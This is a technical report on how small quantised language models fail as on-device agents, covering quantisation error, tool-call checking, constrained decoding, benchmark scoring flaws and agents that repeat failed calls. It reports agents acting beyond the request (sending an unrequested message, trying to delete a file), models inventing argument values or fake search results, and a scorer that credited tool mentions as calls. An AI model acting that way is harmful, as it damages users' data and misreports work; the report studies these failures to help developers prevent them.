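# Safety failures of small quantised language models used as agents

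## How a small quantised model works as an agent

A language model is a program that continues text. It calculates what should come next from the text so far and its many weights, also called parameters, whose values are set in training. The most capable models have too many weights to fit on a phone, and they run in data centres. Small models, with up to about 10 billion parameters, fit in the memory of a phone or laptop, usually after quantisation, in which the developer rounds each weight to store it in about 4 bits instead of 16. In this report, a build is one particular quantised copy, with its own method, settings and software, and its original is the 16-bit model it was made from.

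An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. The model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, builds the model's input, checks the output for tool calls (requests for an action, in a fixed format), runs them and returns the results. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, the documentation for its on-device models on Android, lists practical benefits of running all this on the device: local processing of the user's data, features that work without a connection, and no server cost per request.

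### One request through the loop

Suppose that on Tuesday 8 December 2026 a user tells a phone, "move my 3 pm meeting to Friday and tell Ana". The harness puts a system prompt and a tool list before this request. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions and usually the current date. The tool list gives each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Here it might contain `find_events`, `move_event`, `find_contact` and `send_message`.

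The model's first output is a tool call, something like `find_events(date="2026-12-08", start="15:00")`. A tool call is only text, so nothing happens until the harness recognises it and runs the calendar function. The harness then adds the result to the input: one event, number 4821, "Budget review", with its list of attendees. Then it runs the model again on the whole, longer text. The model has no other record of the task, so if the harness cuts an earlier result to save space, the model can no longer use it.

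On the second pass the model writes `move_event(id=4821, new_start="2026-12-11T15:00")`, and the calendar confirms the change. On the third it looks up "Ana" and gets two people, Ana Costa and Ana Lim. The input contains the information needed to pick the right one, because the attendee list, several hundred tokens earlier, includes Ana Costa but not Ana Lim. On the fourth pass the model sends the message. On the fifth it writes an ordinary sentence with no tool call, so the harness ends the task and shows the sentence to the user.

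Two of these four calls only read data; the other two change the calendar and send a message to another person. A working agent can do without calls that change or send anything. The Android developer O'Reilly (2026), in *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API*, gave a bicycle-hire app an agent with three tools, all of which only look things up. The harness stops after eight turns. Most of O'Reilly's final instructions cover when to call each tool. The model must first find the city's network ID, then use it to list the stations. Other instructions forbid the model to invent stations or guess coordinates. These instructions make mistakes less likely but do not prevent them. O'Reilly also checked the agent's answers by calling the same functions directly.

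### From scores to a tool call

A model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a few digits. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The runtime (the program that executes the model) turns the logits into probabilities and picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats. For a token *i* with logit *z_i* the probability is

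p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. Take the moment at which the model has written `new_start="2026-12-` and the day comes next. With invented logits, and leaving out all other tokens, the figures could look like this:

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (this Friday) | 4.0 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
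| 18 (Friday of next week) | 3.0 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| 04 (last Friday) | 1.0 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

If the runtime samples from these probabilities, the agent books the wrong Friday more than a quarter of the time at temperature 1 and about one time in eight at 0.5. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, which here is the right one. With the same weights, input and software, it should also give the same output every time. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from each of two 16-bit models of about 3 billion parameters, and all of them matched token for token. This repeatability helps with testing, but when the wrong token has the highest logit, greedy decoding produces the mistake on every run. The harness can also use constrained decoding at this step to block each token that would break the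 required format, but both 11 and 18 would pass.

The system prompt, the user's sentence, the model's own earlier output and the tool results all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each part begins and who it comes from, and the chat template is the set of rules for placing them. Each family of models learns its own template in training, so a harness that uses another family's template, or leaves out a marker, gives the model input of a kind that was rare in its training. Templates can also add content. The one for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts a date, which a calendar agent needs to work out which day "Friday" means. Kaya had to keep that date constant so that runs on different days stayed comparable.

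### What quantisation does to the weights

Four bits can represent sixteen values. For example, the weights 0.12, −0.30, 0.07 and 0.45 range from −0.30 to 0.45, so sixteen evenly spaced levels across that range are 0.05 apart. The software replaces each weight with the number of its nearest level, from 0 to 15, and stores the spacing (0.05) and the lowest level (−0.30) once for the whole group.

| Original weight | Stored number | Value when read back | Error |
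|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 8 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 7 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 | 0 |

The effect of the rounding errors depends on the input. A model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the products. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give 0.34 and the rounded ones give 0.30. If the third input is −1 instead, the two errors cancel and both versions give 0.20. Across billions of weights, much of the error cancels and the remainder shifts the logits a little. The highest-scoring token usually stays the same. But if the shift in the calendar example lowered the logit for 11 from 4.0 to 3.4 and raised the logit for 18 from 3.0 to 3.5, greedy decoding would choose 18, the wrong Friday, every time. Kaya describes 4-bit copies as nearly as capable as their originals, and adds that people usually check only capability.

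Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. At 4 bits each they would take 1.5 GB, but the steps and starting points also take up memory. The default 4-bit format in Kaya's study stores these as two 16-bit numbers for each group of 64 weights. This adds half a bit per weight, bringing the total to 4.5 bits per weight, or about 1.7 GB. Smaller groups fit their weights more closely but take more memory. Groups of 32, for example, need 5 bits per weight.

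The same arithmetic works for real files. *Llama-Mobile* (2026) describes an 11-billion-parameter model at 2.7 bits per weight, which should take up about 3.7 GB, and the actual file is 3.73 GB. It runs on a Pixel 8a phone at 3.8 tokens per second, while the 8-bit version does not fit in the phone's memory. Labels indicate bits per weight less exactly than file sizes do. *ThinkBit* (2026) lists a build of Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, labelled Q4_K_M at 397 MB, or about 5.3 bits per weight, compared with 639 MB for the 8-bit file.

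Builds at the same nominal width can still differ a good deal, because there are several ways to choose the rounded values:

- Round-to-nearest is the method of the example above. It looks only at the weights and needs no sample text.
- GPTQ works through a layer's weights in order. After rounding some of them it adjusts those still to come, so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible.
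- AWQ uses sample text to find the inputs that tend to carry large values. It scales up the weights on those inputs before rounding, which makes their relative error smaller.
- GGUF is a file format, used by the open-source runtime llama.cpp, and it can hold many layouts. Q4_0 gives each small block of weights a single scale; Q4_K_M nests blocks inside larger blocks and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.
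- Quantisation-aware training imitates the rounding while training continues, so that the weights settle at values that survive it.

The name of a quantisation method is not enough to tell whether a build works. Kaya used the same software to make GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The Llama build was close to the original model by a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, but the Qwen build was broken, and Kaya excluded it.

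Below 4 bits the choice of method matters far more. *The Battery Price of edge AI*, a 2026 study, treats 2 to 6 bits as the practical range for phones, but accuracy can fall sharply at the lower end. *Right On Q* (2026) compares methods on Qwen3-1.7B, which averages 67.6 before quantisation across nine tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. At 3 bits the average falls to 16.1 with GPTQ, 57.4 with a method of quantisation-aware training called ReasoningQAT, and 60.8 with the paper's own method. At 2 bits GPTQ scores 2.5 and the paper's method 45.2. None of the nine tests involves tools, so the scores don't measure how well any of these builds would run an agent. Model makers quantise both during and after training. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Meta quantised its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models once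 with quantisation-aware training and once with SpinQuant, a method applied after training that mathematically rotates the weights to reduce extreme values.

A developer can also quantise the KV cache with any of these builds. The cache stores the keys and values for every token already in the input, so the runtime doesn't have to recompute them at each step. It grows with the length of the task. A model with 28 layers, each of which keeps keys and values for 8 heads of 128 numbers, stores 57,344 numbers per token. At 16 bits and 8,192 tokens, that comes to 0.94 GB, more than half the size of the 4-bit weights in the earlier calculation. Storing the cache in fewer bits saves much of this memory but introduces errors into the model's record of the system prompt, the tool list and the results so far, including details such as event number 4821.

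### What phones run in late 2026

According to the survey, flagship phones can run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters in 4-bit form. On Android the standard small model is Gemini Nano, which the operating system shares among apps. It was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to *Gemma 4* (McCullough, 2026). The newest version, Nano 4, comes in two sizes that Google built on its open models Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. According to InfoQ (2026), E2B needs 8 GB of working memory and 2 GB of storage, and E4B needs 12 GB and 4 GB. When Google opened the preview of these models to developers in April, it did not yet support tool calling, which Google planned to add.

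Google's overview now describes a class called AgentRunner, which keeps the conversation history and runs loops of several tool calls, so that part of the harness comes ready-made. The tools can be AppFunctions, an Android mechanism through which an app offers its functions and data to agents on the device (Shi, 2026, *Top AI on Android updates for building intelligent experiences from Google I/O*). All this is new, and O'Reilly's project of November 2026 uses version 1.0.0-alpha1 of the agent library. An alpha label normally means that developers should expect changes.

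Two conditions in Google's overview affect safety. First, an app's agent will run on different models on different phones, so a test on one model does not cover the others: Nano 4 on the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's latest folding phones, Nano 3 on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26, and Nano 2 on a range of others. Second, the model runs only while the app is in the foreground. If the user switches to another app after the second step of the calendar request, the agent will have moved the meeting but not told Ana. For long tasks, Android Developers Blog's *Build intelligent Android apps* (2026) recommends running the agent on a server, since the phone may close the app and lose the agent's progress.

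Apple announced two on-device models in June 2026. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, but it keeps most of them in flash storage and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time, so it is small only in its active parameters. Apple compressed both models with quantisation-aware training, but the announcement does not give the number of bits. Apple presents AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on servers, as a model for agentic tool use, but developers can also build agents on the device. According to the documentation, *Foundation Models*, Apple's programming framework lets the model call tools that gather information or "perform side effects", and guarantees that structured output has the type the developer defined.

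Developers who use Apple's on-device model do not control when it changes, because it changes when the user updates the system. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists a new model with iOS 26.4 and another with iOS 27, and each time tells developers to test their prompts again. An agent that passed its checks in the spring may be running on different weights by the autumn.

Developers who want a fixed model can ship their own, and many are available. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* covers 39 models from makers including Alibaba, Google, IBM, Liquid AI and NVIDIA. Each fits in 8 GB after quantisation, including the KV cache for a context of about 8,000 tokens. The company runs builds of 4 bits or fewer in llama.cpp on an iPhone 17 Pro and a Galaxy S26 Ultra. A high headline score is weak evidence that a model will make a good agent, because the score averages five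 tests and only one, a subset of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), concerns tool calls. The others cover knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction-following.

### Where failures come from

Suppose the agent gives Ana the wrong date for Friday. The model may be too small to handle dates reliably, in which case the 16-bit original makes the same mistake. The error may instead come from rounding the weights, in which case the original gets the date right and the quantised build gets it wrong. Or the harness may be at fault, for instance because it left today's date out of the system prompt or applied the wrong chat template. A harness can also fail to recognise a valid tool call and show it to the user as text.

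A developer can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time. Running the original model in the same harness isolates the effect of rounding. Running a larger model from the same family, at the same precision and in the same harness, gives an idea of the effect of size. Running the same build in a different harness tests the effect of the harness. In practice, developers can rarely change only one thing. A 16-bit original may not fit on the phone, so the developer runs it on a workstation, perhaps with different software, and precision is no longer the only difference. Kaya dealt with this by comparing each llama.cpp build with a 16-bit copy that also ran in llama.cpp.

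The causes also overlap. A vague tool description may make a small model fail where a large one would not, and blaming the size rather than the harness is then somewhat arbitrary. Parameter count also doesn't set a fixed limit on what a model can do. In Apple's own tests, human graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter AFM 3 Core on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor, which is the same size, on 23.3%. Separating the causes is still useful because their remedies differ. A developer can correct a harness in an afternoon and replace a bad build with another, but if the model is too small for the task, the developer needs a different model or a narrower task.

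The user in this example made a reasonable request, and no attacker was involved. Much of the literature on AI safety concerns people who try to misuse a model, and an agent on a phone has to cope with them too, but it can also cause harm when nobody intends any. If a chatbot names the wrong Friday, the user reads a wrong sentence and may well notice. An agent that makes the same error moves the meeting and sends the message to Ana before the user has read anything. If it had picked Ana Lim, it would have disclosed the meeting to someone with no part in it. Later steps also build on earlier ones, so the final report to the user can match a calendar entry that is wrong. According to Google's overview, developers are "solely responsible for the safety of their API client" and for their users' experience of the app.

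## Checking that tool calls are valid and correct

Developers need different checks for whether a tool call can run and whether it fits the request. If the harness cannot run a call, the call has no effect and the task stalls. A call that runs but does not fit the request can cause harm, for example by moving the wrong meeting. Most of the available software catches only calls that cannot run.

### Kinds of wrong call

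The table below uses the earlier request, "move my 3 pm meeting to Friday and tell Ana", except in the row on needless calls. A schema is a machine-readable description of a tool that gives its name, its arguments, the type of each argument, and which arguments are required.

| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | `move_event(id=4821, new_start="2026-12-` and then nothing | Parser |
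| Tool that does not exist | `reschedule_event(id=4821, …)` | Tool list |
| Wrong or missing argument | `move_event(id=4821, date="2026-12-11")`, with no `new_start` | Schema |
| Wrong type | `move_event(id="Budget review", …)`, where the ID must be a number | Schema |
| Wrong value | `new_start="2026-12-18T15:00"`, a week late | Comparison with the request |
| Needless call | The user asks how to word an apology to Ana, and the agent sends her one | Comparison with the request |
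| Missing call | The agent moves the meeting and never messages Ana | Comparison with the request |

The harness can catch unparseable text, unknown tools, bad arguments and wrong types by comparing the call with the tool list, so it needs no information about what the user wanted. Quantisation can make invented tool names more common, but they do no damage if the harness rejects them. Substituting the nearest real tool removes that protection.

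The wrong date passes all of these checks, since 18 December is a real date in the right format. Rules inside the tool help a little. If `move_event` refuses past dates, it stops a move to last Friday, 4 December, but not one to the 18th.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and reports a similar list of seven error types from the ToolScan benchmark, which also counts repeated calls. It also describes a study in which models missing a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking the user. A schema can make this worse. If `send_message` requires a phone number and the input contains none, the only valid call contains an invented number. A tool for asking the user a question gives the model another valid option.

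### What small models score

The usual public test of tool calls is the Berkeley leaderboard, BFCL. The phone benchmark mentioned earlier uses 640 of its tasks, which Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* divides into three equally weighted parts. In 200 tasks, the model must choose the right function among several and fill in its arguments. Another 200 run over several turns. In the remaining 240, no tool fits, and the model should decline to call one. A task counts as failed if llama.cpp cannot parse a call.

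According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), the best score on this subset at the launch in August 2026 was 77%, from Qwen3.5 9B without reasoning. Nanbeige4.2-3B, with a third of the parameters, reached 76%. Because the score is an average, a model that was perfect at choosing and at declining would score 77% even if it completed only 31% of the multi-turn tasks. Those tasks are the closest to an agent's work. According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), they typically take 3 to 10 turns in simulated environments such as a file system or a support-ticket system.

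Scores on the full BFCL version 4 are lower. The model card of *CloudSurf 4B FC*, a version of Google's Gemma 4 fine-tuned for function calling, reports 54.9 for that model and 39.4 for the stock Gemma under the same conditions.

*Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) reports separate scores for single and multiple calls. The first four columns below come from version 3 of BFCL, and the last comes from NESTful, a benchmark in which later calls need the results of earlier ones, just as `move_event` needs the ID from `find_events`.

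| Model | One call, one tool offered | One call, several tools offered | Several calls, one tool | Several calls, several tools | Dependent calls (NESTful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91.8% | 91.5% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 88.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.5% | 96.0% | 91.5% | 89.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.8% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

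The Qwen models' scores fell by up to about 11 points on independent calls and by far more on dependent calls, though the dependent calls were tested on NESTful, which differs from BFCL in other ways too. On NESTful, Qwen3-8B scored 0.98 out of 1 for naming the right functions but 0.77 for their parameters, and it got the full sequence right in only about a quarter of tasks. Quantisation does not explain these falls, because Popescu and colleagues tested the released models, not 4-bit builds.

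Size explains only some of the results. On API-Bank, a benchmark made up mostly of single calls, every output from the three Qwen models parsed, but only 79.4%, 78.7% and 79.9% of the calls were correct, in order of size. Accuracy barely changed between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Size does not explain the zeros for Llama-3.2-3B either, because the 3-billion-parameter base model from the same family reached 69.0% on several calls to one tool after fine-tuning on a public function-calling dataset. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) cites a survey of models under 3 billion parameters that also credits most gains to targeted fine-tuning rather than scale. But *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model in the Apertus family remains weak at parallel calls, while the 70-billion-parameter model no longer has this problem.

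### Values the agent does not have yet

*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) examines errors in multi-step tasks. Its program, FuncBenchGen, generates functions with random names, some of which need the outputs of others as inputs. The model sees the functions and a few starting values, and must find the order of calls that leads to a target value. A function that receives a wrong input returns a wrong number, with no error message. Because the program has every correct value, it can classify each bad call automatically.

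Across seven models, calls to nonexistent functions made up at most 2.4% of errors, and calls with the wrong number of inputs at most 0.9%. Between 67% and 81% of errors used a value that no earlier call had established. In the calendar task, for example, a model would make this error by calling `move_event` with an event ID before `find_events` had returned one. Another 18% to 33% used a wrong value for something the model had already looked up. At least 97% of each model's errors were therefore in calls that would pass a schema check.

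None of the seven models, which included GPT-5 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, was small. A model that fits on a phone may well produce more malformed calls. Still, the high parse rates on API-Bank suggest that the better small models' errors are also mainly in the content of their calls.

Maekawa and colleagues tried changing the harness so that every tool result also listed all the values found so far. GPT-5's success rate on tasks needing five calls rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. The harness can also keep its own list of the IDs that tools have returned and reject any call that uses an ID not on the list. This would stop a call with an invented event number, but not a message sent to Ana Lim instead of Ana Costa, because both contact IDs are real.

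### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding prevents format errors as the model generates a tool call. Suppose an agent has three tools, `read_file`, `delete_file` and `delete_folder`, that each take a `path`.

1. Before the model runs, the runtime turns the tool list into a state machine, which records the tokens that may come next at each point in a call.
2. At each step, once the model has computed its logits, the runtime sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Its probability becomes zero, and the allowed tokens share the whole probability between them.
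3. The runtime picks one of the allowed tokens, moves to the next state and repeats.

In this example, the call must open with `{"name": "`, followed by `read` or `delete`. Only `_file` or `_folder` can come after `delete`. The text is then fixed up to the path, which can be almost any string. A call in the required format can therefore still have the wrong tool, the wrong path or both.

Suppose the user says "delete the old draft in my Work folder", and the model has written `delete`. With invented logits, and leaving out all other tokens, the next step could look like this:

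| Next token | Logit | Probability without constraint | Probability with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_document` | 3.0 | 50.6% | 0% |
| `_folder` | 2.5 | 30.7% | 62.2% |
| `_file` | 2.0 | 18.6% | 37.8% |

Without the constraint, greedy decoding produces `delete_document`. No such tool exists, so the harness rejects the call and the user loses nothing. With the constraint, greedy decoding produces `delete_folder`, and the model may well fill in `/Work` as the path. That call is fully valid, and it deletes the whole folder. The constraint removes the harmless wrong answer without making folders any more likely relative to files, since `_folder` is about 1.6 times as likely as `_file` in both columns.

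### What the constraint costs

Enforcing an output format seems to lower a model's scores only slightly on ordinary questions. Earlier work found that telling a model to answer in a format such as JSON lowered its scores by about 3.9 points on average, and that enforcing the format during decoding lowered them by only another 1.6. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) cites these figures and tests whether they hold for tool calls, where the constraint also limits which answers are possible.

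Lee gave three small Qwen3 models 200 requests, each in two versions. In one version, the ten available tools included a suitable one. In the other, no tool was suitable and the right answer was "None". Constrained generation allowed only the ten tool names and "None", so the model could always decline. The table shows the change from free to constrained generation, in percentage points, for requests in English.

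| Model | Chose the right tool | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +17.0 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +11.2 | −26.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +59.6 | −8.8 |

Most of the 4B model's large gain came from stopping each answer after one line, which the constrained version did in addition to blocking tokens. Stopping early added 53.7 points on its own. Lee counts an answer that names two or more tools as wrong, so a model that explains its choice at length is more likely to be marked wrong.

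If needless and missed calls matter equally, then on these figures the constraint raises overall accuracy only when the share of requests that need a tool exceeds about 63% for the 0.6B model, 70% for the 1.7B and 13% for the 4B. These thresholds are higher if a needless call does more harm than a missed one, as it would with `delete_folder`. The losses also vary by language. With requests in Korean, the rate at which the models correctly declined to call a tool changed by −0.5, −24.5 and +1.5 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

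Lee also examined 698 cases in which constrained decoding turned a wrong answer into a correct decision to decline. In 545 of them, the unconstrained output had contained no readable answer. Constrained decoding mostly repairs such outputs, so developers should not expect it to improve the choice between acting and declining. Training can improve that choice. The 8B Apertus model's score for declining nearly doubled after its developers added tool lists to training conversations that never used a tool.

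A constraint on output format can also stop an agent from calling tools at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) tested six open-weight models on tasks that required a search, with five runs in each condition. With tools switched on, every model called them in every run. When the final answer also had to follow a JSON schema, none of the six called a tool. The rate stayed at zero with an instruction to use the tools, with a setting that made a call compulsory, and after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples.

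Li and colleagues traced the cause to the serving software, which applied the JSON schema from the first token. The required JSON starts with a brace, but a tool call in the Qwen format starts with an angle bracket, so the runtime blocked the bracket and the model could not begin a call. Some models then returned empty lists, and others filled the fields with made-up search results.

These models had between 20 and 397 billion parameters, but the block acts after the model has computed its logits, so it would also affect a small model with the same settings. Running the model twice, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema and no tools, brought tool use back to 100%, but the extra pass takes longer on a phone.

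### How scoring can mislead

A developer who tests a small model's tool calls also depends on the program that scores them. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two Spanish-language cybersecurity models with the same design and tokenizer. On an automatic test of tool use, the model with about 600 million parameters scored 0.660 and the one with about 1 billion scored 0.650. In use, however, the smaller model wrote well-formed calls, while nobody had ever seen the larger one write a call.

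The scorer could give credit whenever the expected tool's name appeared anywhere in the reply, so a model could pass by writing about a tool without calling it. Santillana replaced this with a stricter check that gave each model prompts from its own training data, including the list of tools, and counted only a well-formed call as a pass. The 600-million-parameter model passed six out of six, with sensible arguments that differed from the training examples. Every tested version of the larger model failed all of its four to six prompts. At the point where a call should begin, the larger model gave the opening marker a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Six prompts are too few to rank two similar models, but they are enough to show that a model does not make calls.

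After further training, the larger model produced well-formed calls on 96% of the 269 examples in the training set, but it now called tools too readily. On prompts that needed no tool but mentioned a shell command or a known software vulnerability, it answered without a call only 17% of the time, and the smaller model did so only 9% of the time. This problem would not show up in tests that lack such prompts.

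Scorers can also underrate a model. An earlier version of Santillana's harness left out the list of tools and deleted special tokens from the output before scoring, so even a perfect call would have counted as missing. The *CloudSurf 4B FC* card reports that removing a stray end-of-call marker from the stock Gemma 4's output raised its BFCL multi-turn score from 19.5 to 33.1, with no change to the weights. Artificial Analysis lists similar faults in phone software, including chat templates that fail to show tool calls and parsers that keep only one of several parallel calls. Developers should read some raw outputs before blaming a low score on the model's size or on quantisation.

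For whole tasks, scoring the result is safer than scoring the text of the calls. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) runs each task in real software and then uses a script to check the final state. For the calendar request, such a script would check that event 4821 now starts at 3 pm on 11 December, that Ana Costa has one new message with the right date, and that nothing else has changed. This catches a missing or needless call and accepts any order of steps that works.

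### The order of checks

In the finished agent, the harness should check each call in a fixed order before running it, and stop at the first failure.

1. **Parse.** Is the output a complete call in the expected format? The harness should reject a truncated call and not try to complete it.
2. **Schema.** Does the tool exist, and does the call have the required arguments, with the right names and types?
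3. **Existence.** Does the event, contact or file exist, and did its ID come from the user or from an earlier tool result?
4. **Match with the request.** Is this the action the user asked for, on the right object and with the right values?

The call to delete `/Work` passes the first three checks because the folder exists and the user mentioned it. Only the fourth check can stop it, and no general program can fully perform that check because it would have to understand the request. Ordinary code can still do parts of it. The harness can work out the date of "Friday" itself and compare it with the model's value. It can also show the user what the call would do, for example "Delete the folder Work and the 140 files in it?". A missing call can only be detected at the end of the task, so the harness also has to compare the completed actions with the request before it reports success.

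The developer should log failures separately for each check, because different failures often need different repairs. A large number of parse failures suggests a fault in the chat template or the parser. Schema failures often need clearer tool descriptions or constrained decoding, while existence failures often need known values to be restated with each result. If most failures are calls that do not match the request, changing the format will not help.

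## Stopping an agent from repeating a failed call

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and its error message to the input and runs the model again, so that the model can correct the call. With some very small models, this makes the model more likely to repeat the failed call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured the effect in six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters from the SmolLM2, Qwen and Llama families. All six ran at 32-bit precision, so quantisation did not affect the results.

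### Measuring the effect of a failed call

Most of the measurements come from a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, a calendar and messages. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each in a known way. For example, `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')` became `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, which fails because the tool has no argument of that name. Gumaan then computed the probability that a model would write the broken call, before the attempt and again with the failed call and its error in the input. The difference between the logarithms is the corrective gain:

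G = log P(failed call | input before the attempt) − log P(failed call | input with the call and its error)

A positive gain (G) means that the record of the failure made a repeat less likely, as the developer intends. In a hypothetical case where the probability of a repeat rose from 1% to 20%, G would be ln 0.01 − ln 0.20 = −3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

The record of a failed call contains the call's exact text, which the model can copy, and an error showing that the call failed. To separate the effects of these two parts, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral reply, "Call recorded." The copying term is the rise in the call's log-probability from no record to the neutral record. The meaning term is the further change when the error replaces the neutral reply. The two terms add up to −G. If the neutral record in the invented example raised the probability from 1% to 15%,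 the copying term would be ln 0.15 − ln 0.01 = 2.7 and the meaning term would be ln 0.20 − ln 0.15 = 0.3.

The gain was negative for all six models. It averaged −17.4 nats for a whole call, or −1.03 per token, which makes each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as likely. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect. The meaning term also raised the probability slightly, perhaps because error messages repeat the names of the tool and its arguments. In a second test, with three models and real Python errors, the meaning term slightly lowered the probability for at least one model, but copying had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

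Gumaan also compared four candidates for the next call: the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of their total probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding would have repeated the failed call exactly in 0% of cases before the failure and 19% after. Nearly all of these repeats come from the three SmolLM2 models, at 43%, 41% and 27%. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated the call in 3% of cases, and Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did. The SmolLM2 model at 27% is the largest of the six models, so size alone does not explain exact repeats.

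### Four remedies on one transcript

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own calls on 24 tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps. In one task, the agent converted 88 km to 54.6806 miles and tried to save the result with `write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`. The call failed, apparently because `str(...)` is code and the tool accepts only plain values. With the standard harness, the agent wrote this call in all five remaining steps. Gumaan chose this task because it had the highest number of exact repeats.

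| Remedy | What the harness does | What the agent did after the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model in the system prompt not to repeat a failed call | Tried to read and then delete a file in a folder called `observations`, tried to list that folder, then listed another folder twice |
| Description | Replaces the failed call with a short note on which tool failed and why | Wrote the same call five times |
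| Ban | Leaves the input alone and blocks the exact text of the failed call | Wrote the call once, then four more times with pieces of the error message as an extra argument |
| Deletion | Removes the failed call and its error from the input | Wrote the same call five times |

No remedy solved this task. Over all 24 tasks, the results were:

| Harness | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
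|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Instruction | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Description and ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deletion | 80% | 67% | 33% |

The description removed 76% of the effect on the failed call's log-probability. Gumaan also tried a note saying only that an attempt had failed. In the two models tested, it worked at least as well as the description, so the benefit comes from leaving out the text of the call. The fall from 31% to 16% in the 24 tasks could be due to chance. Even with a description, the model can still arrive at the same wrong call from the request and the tool list, as it seems to have done in the transcript.

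The ban on repeating a failed call works on the logits, like constrained decoding. When the model has written all but the last token of a failed call, the runtime blocks that last token. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which usually begins the same way. The ban reduced repeats more than any other single remedy, but the agent did not solve more tasks. In the transcript, the agent kept the faulty `str(54.6806)` and only added to it.

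Telling the model not to repeat itself barely changed the log-probability of the failed call (+0.07 nats), yet the agent solved more tasks. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. In the transcript, the agent departed from its usual path before any call had failed, so in that case the instruction had an effect other than preventing a repeat. The instruction also led the agent to try to delete a file, but the attempt failed. Gumaan warns that an agent that keeps trying new calls may do more damage than one that is stuck.

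Deleting a failed call restores the model's input to what it was before the attempt. When the agent makes its own mistakes, that input is the one that produced the failed call. Greedy decoding is repeatable, so the agent writes the same call again until it runs out of steps. Five identical failures include four repeats, a rate of 80%, which is close to the highest possible in six steps. With sampling, the model could choose a different call. Judged by corrective gain alone, deletion would still be a perfect remedy, because it returns the probability of the failed call to its value before the attempt.

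The constructed errors probably understate how often a model repeats its own errors. Qwen2.5-0.5B exactly repeated 3% of the constructed errors, but 31% of its failed calls in the free runs were repeats. A model's own mistake was already its most likely output, so the model can easily produce it again. But the free runs cover only one model, and 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a call. No change to the record of failures can fix that problem. All six models are also smaller than the 2- to 4-billion-parameter models that phones now run.

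### Repeated calls in larger models

The effect seems to reverse in somewhat larger models. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, measured corrective gain in open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. It averaged about +0.5 nats per token and was negative in only about 12% of cases. The errors they studied differ from Gumaan's, so size may not be the only reason for the reversal.

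Many of these models had the opposite fault and did not retry when they should have. In the test, the right response to a temporary error, such as a dropped connection, was to repeat the call. Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. Llama-3.1-8B retried in 98% of these cases, but it stopped in only 2% of cases where no retry could fix the error, such as a refused permission.

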